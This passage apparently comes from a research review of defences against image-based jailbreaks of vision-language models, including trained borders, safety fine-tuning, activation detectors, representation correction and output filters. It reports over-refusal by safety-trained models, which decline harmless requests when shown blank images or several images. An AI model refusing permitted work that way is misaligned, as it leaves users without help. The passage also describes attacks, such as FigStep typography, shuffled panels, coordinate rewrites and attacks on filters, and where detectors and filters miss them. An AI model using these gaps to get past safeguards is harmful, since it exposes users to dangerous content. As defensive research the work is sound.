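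To train the border, the researchers first computed a harmfulness direction v, the average internal vector for 470 refused requests minus the average for 470 harmless ones, scaled to length 1. An input with internal vector h then has the score s = v · h. The main training loss is

- max(0, μ₊ − s) for a harmful request
- max(0, s − μ₋) for a harmless one

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the two original groups. The loss pushes a harmful request's score up to μ₊ and a harmless one's down to μ₋, then stops. In preliminary tests, pushing without a limit severely damaged the model's usefulness. The training pays off on LLaVA-1.5 13B: when the researchers trained the border only to produce the desired replies, FigStep success was 33.0% instead of 15.8%.

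FigStep played no part in training the border, so the result carries over to one unfamiliar kind of picture, but it carries over poorly to other models. The researchers put the border trained on LLaVA-1.5 13B around pictures for three other models and compared it with the static instruction alone. The border lowered FigStep success from 3.2% to 2.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 32.6% to 29.6% for DeepSeek-VL-7B and from 0.6% to zero for LLaVA-1.5 7B. In that setting the instruction provides nearly all the protection, so a company that can't train a border on the model it uses gains little from adding one.

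The more capable model, Qwen2-VL-7B, also got worse at reading text in pictures. Its score fell from 67.6 to 65.2 with the instruction and to 62.2 with both the instruction and the border, though LLaVA-1.5 13B's rose slightly. Adding the border selectively avoids much of the general loss in performance. When the researchers added it only after ECSO's self-check had flagged a reply, FigStep success for LLaVA-1.5 13B was 13.2% and the model's score on harmless questions stayed within 1.5 points of the undefended model's. Adding the border to every picture lowered FigStep success to 5.8% but reduced the score on harmless questions by about 7 points.

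The researchers also tested 100 images with noise computed from the model's internals. The model resisted 93% of them with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels. This test didn't cover attacks that rearrange panels or fragments.

### Safety training on images

VLGuard is a set of about 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless training examples. According to *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), which introduced it, each harmless image comes with one safe and one unsafe instruction, and each harmful image with a single instruction that the model should decline. Ding and colleagues trained several models on it and also tried text-only safety training. Besides FigStep, they used MSSBench, in which the same question is safe with one picture and unsafe with another. These are the results for InternVL2.5-8B:

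| Training | FigStep success | Unsafe situations handled safely | Safe situations answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 38.8% | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| Text only | 30.6% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| VLGuard with explained refusals | 0.6% | 35.4% | 88.3% |

Training on VLGuard made the model far more cautious on MSSBench but no better at recognising which situation was unsafe, although VLGuard looks like a complete solution on FigStep. The blank-image study's formulas for separation and threshold, applied without the small correction, give a separation of 0.84 before training and 0.60 after, while the threshold falls from 2.30 to 0.04. The difference in separation means little because the figures before training rest on very few cautious replies, but there is no sign of improvement. These results agree with the earlier finding that models trained on VLGuard often refuse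 safe instructions accompanied by a white image.

Rewriting the refusals so that they explain the danger before declining kept the model more useful. Separation was then 0.82, about where it started.

The loss of accuracy can be larger on inputs with several images. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on a multi-image test fell from 62.9% to 45.8% after fine-tuning on VLGuard, and most of the failed replies that Ding and colleagues examined began with an apology. InternVL2.5-8B lost only 2 points.

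VLGuard also offers limited protection against layouts missing from its examples. For example, a VLGuard model answered far more harmful requests under Zhao and colleagues' repeated shuffles. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) found that safety training on one style of rendered text protected well against related styles but only partly against requests paired with a relevant picture.

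The obvious remedy is to train on more varied examples. OpenAI tried an early version with GPT-4V by replacing words with pictures, and Shayegani and colleagues' success with varied image positions is direct evidence that varied layouts can help. Ding and colleagues built MIS, a dataset for requests with several images. Each of its 4,000 training examples combines two pictures with a text, and the reply describes the pictures and reasons about the danger before declining. The text reveals a dangerous aim in the training examples but is neutral in the test, where the harm comes from combining the pictures, such as a camera and a bedroom, so the test measures more than memory of the training format.

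Ding and colleagues report that training InternVL2.5-8B on MIS greatly reduced attack success on several safety benchmarks and raised average accuracy on five general benchmarks by 0.83%. The gain is reassuring after VLGuard's losses, but those five benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless requests that sound risky. MIS uses whole pictures, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of safety training on shuffled fragments or comic panels.

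Training data can also discourage a model from refusing merely because a request includes an image. For *Compositional Unalignment*, a larger model wrote two questions about the same everyday photograph, one harmful when combined with the photograph and one harmless, and kept the pair only if it passed three checks. A model that refused whenever it received an image would get half of these examples wrong. The same approach could work for layout if harmful and harmless requests used the same panels, fonts and fragments.

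### Detecting harm from the model's internal state

A model's internal activations may contain signs that a request is harmful even when the model doesn't refuse it. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for these signs before the model writes anything. At each layer, it converts the internal vector at the last input token into a score for every word in the vocabulary. It then computes the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector that marks words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

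The method uses a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers that best separate the two. It adds up the similarities over those layers and flags the request if the total exceeds a chosen limit. It needs no training and no second run of the model.

Jiang and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

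| AUROC | LLaVA-1.6 7B | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, FigStep questions as text | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| HiddenDetect, FigStep pictures | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |
| HiddenDetect, MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| JailGuard, FigStep pictures | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.655 |

If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.846 set to catch 90% of the harmful requests would also flag about 44% of the harmless ones. With an AUROC of 0.997 and the same catch rate, it would flag about 0.5%.

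Detection is weaker on FigStep's pictures than on its typed questions for all three models, so the detector's performance also depends on how a request is presented. Jiang and colleagues found that refusal signals tend to peak in later layers when a harmful request comes with a generated picture, and that later peaks are associated with higher attack success.

The MM-SafetyBench scores probably overstate how well the detector would work in everyday use. All the harmless image requests came from MM-Vet, a set of general questions, which a detector can partly tell from harmful ones by their style. The examples used to select the layers also appear to include requests in the benchmarks' standard wording. On XSTest, a text set with harmless questions that sound dangerous, AUROC for LLaVA dropped to 0.868. The test sets contain no shuffled pictures or comics, and the attacks were not designed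 to avoid the detector. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial inputs may still evade it.

### Correcting the internal state

Instead of flagging a request, a defence can undo part of what the image does to the model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, compute a direction d that points from the average internal vector of refused requests to that of harmful requests the model answered. They then measure how far the image moved the current request in that direction and subtract that part:

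s = (h with image − h with text only) · d

h′ = h with image − s d

They base this on a disputed explanation of why images weaken refusal. Earlier papers argued that an image makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. Wei and colleagues object that those papers often removed the harmful words from the text, so the new wording could have weakened refusal instead. When the text was explicitly harmful, they found that the model's vectors for the harmful requests it answered remained separate from those for harmless requests, and that many of the harmful replies contained warnings. In their view, the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. The warnings are the weaker evidence, because a model can produce them as a learned pattern, without recognising harm.

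They report that the correction significantly improved the safety of three models while preserving usefulness. In a rare check on unfamiliar layouts, they used a direction computed from one dataset and found that the shift was larger for answered requests than for refused ones under three attacks they class as geometry-based. But adding an image makes LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the three models, more willing to answer, so the results may not carry over to models that an image makes stricter. The correction also requires extra computation to obtain the text-only vector.

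GuardAlign, the method of Zhu and colleagues, combines a change to the picture with one inside the model. CLIP compares each patch with written descriptions of harmful content, and the method blacks out patches that match too closely. The score of patch m is

d(m) = Σₙ T(m, n) [1 − cos(xₘ, zₙ)]

where xₘ is the patch's vector, zₙ is the vector of description n, and T(m, n) is the weight given to that match. The weights come from optimal transport, a technique that finds the cheapest way to match one set of items to another. A low score means a close match. GuardAlign also puts a safety sentence before the request and strengthens attention to it in the middle layers, because models sometimes begin with a refusal and then answer anyway.

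With both parts of the defence, unsafe replies to FigStep fell from 58.6% to 3.4% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 45.2% to 11.2% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 41.6% to 3.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose slightly for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 78.51% to 79.21%. The time to run one benchmark rose from 37 to 42 minutes. The low rates of unsafe replies depend on how replies are judged. When every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, the FigStep rate for LLaVA-1.5 7B was 86.4% without the defence and 25.4% with it.

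It is unclear how much masking (blacking out patches) contributes, because the experiments don't test it alone on LLaVA. On GPT-4V and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose attention outsiders can't change, masking alone raised safety scores by at most 0.21 on a scale of 0 to 10. The paper also offers a proof that its patch scores classify at least as well as plain cosine similarity, but the proof is invalid because its last step treats an upper limit on cosine similarity's error as a lower limit.

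Masking individual patches should work worst when a harmful meaning emerges only from the arrangement of several harmless panels, because no single patch then matches a description of harm. Zhu and colleagues tested attackers who try to spread harmful content thinly over many patches, and unsafe replies stayed below 4%. However, those attackers used computed pixel noise, so the result doesn't show how well masking works when someone divides a scene among panels.

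Fu and colleagues remove many directions at once. They collect activations, the outputs of units in the middle layers, for harmful and harmless requests. They then look for directions u along which the harmful ones vary most relative to the harmless ones:

λ = (uᵀ C_harmful u) / (uᵀ C_harmless u)

Each C is a covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. A direction with a λ of 5 has five times as much variance among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The method removes the 256 directions with the highest λ, separately for image and text tokens, and combines the results.

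Attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 36.3% to 8.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 36.5% to 9.1% for LLaVA-OneVision. A control using random directions left both rates almost unchanged, so the choice of directions matters. Correcting only the text tokens left Qwen2.5-VL at 26.7%, and correcting only the image tokens left it at 17.5%. MM-Vet scores fell by 5.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2% for LLaVA-OneVision, which Fu and colleagues attribute to changes in features needed to answer complex questions. Their results on a second benchmark are harder to interpret because two tables give different rates for undefended LLaVA-OneVision, 45.71% and 22.03%.

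The directions come from jailbreak images, FigStep pictures and images with adversarial noise. Fu and colleagues call the defence transferable because it also resists noise attacks that were not used to build it. Shuffled pictures and comics would be a harder test, because their harm may not vary along the same directions.

### Judging the answer instead of the image

An output filter checks the reply before the user receives it. Harmful instructions read much the same whether the request came as typed words, a comic or four shuffled pieces, so the filter doesn't have to handle unfamiliar layouts. Developers can also build it from text examples alone, which are plentiful.

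Azulay and colleagues tested a small text classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on replies to the visual attack that had worked well against Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. However, they tested only this attack, and refusals are easy to recognise as harmless. Testing the classifier on helpful answers about medicines or computer security would give a better measure of false alarms.

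A filter that works equally well for every layout still leaves the whole system sensitive to layout. If a model answers a share A of harmful requests in a given layout, and the filter misses a share M of the harmful answers, then A × M of the requests succeed. If the filter misses 10%, a layout that raises A from 10% to 40% still quadruples the share of requests that succeed, from 1% to 4%, although both figures are a tenth of what they would be without the filter.

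False alarms may be the larger drawback in a popular service, where harmful replies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 harmful replies and about 10,000 harmless ones in every million. The judges in the comic study also wrongly flagged some replies to harmless requests.

A filter that checks only the model's replies misses some failures. It can't restore an answer that the model has wrongly refused, so it doesn't reduce the over-refusal caused by a blank image. It can also miss a wrong answer caused by a misleading label, because such answers usually contain no harmful words. Other replies are harmful only together with the picture, such as "the one on the left" in answer to a question about which part to attack. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) rewrites harmful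 requests as tasks in which the model has to locate something in an image and reply with coordinates. The coordinates alone give a filter almost no evidence of harm. Giving the filter the image as well would help, but it would then have to interpret the layout too.

Attackers can also target the filter. In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues combined methods for attacking models and their filters, and reported an overall success rate of 58.5% across 17 models.
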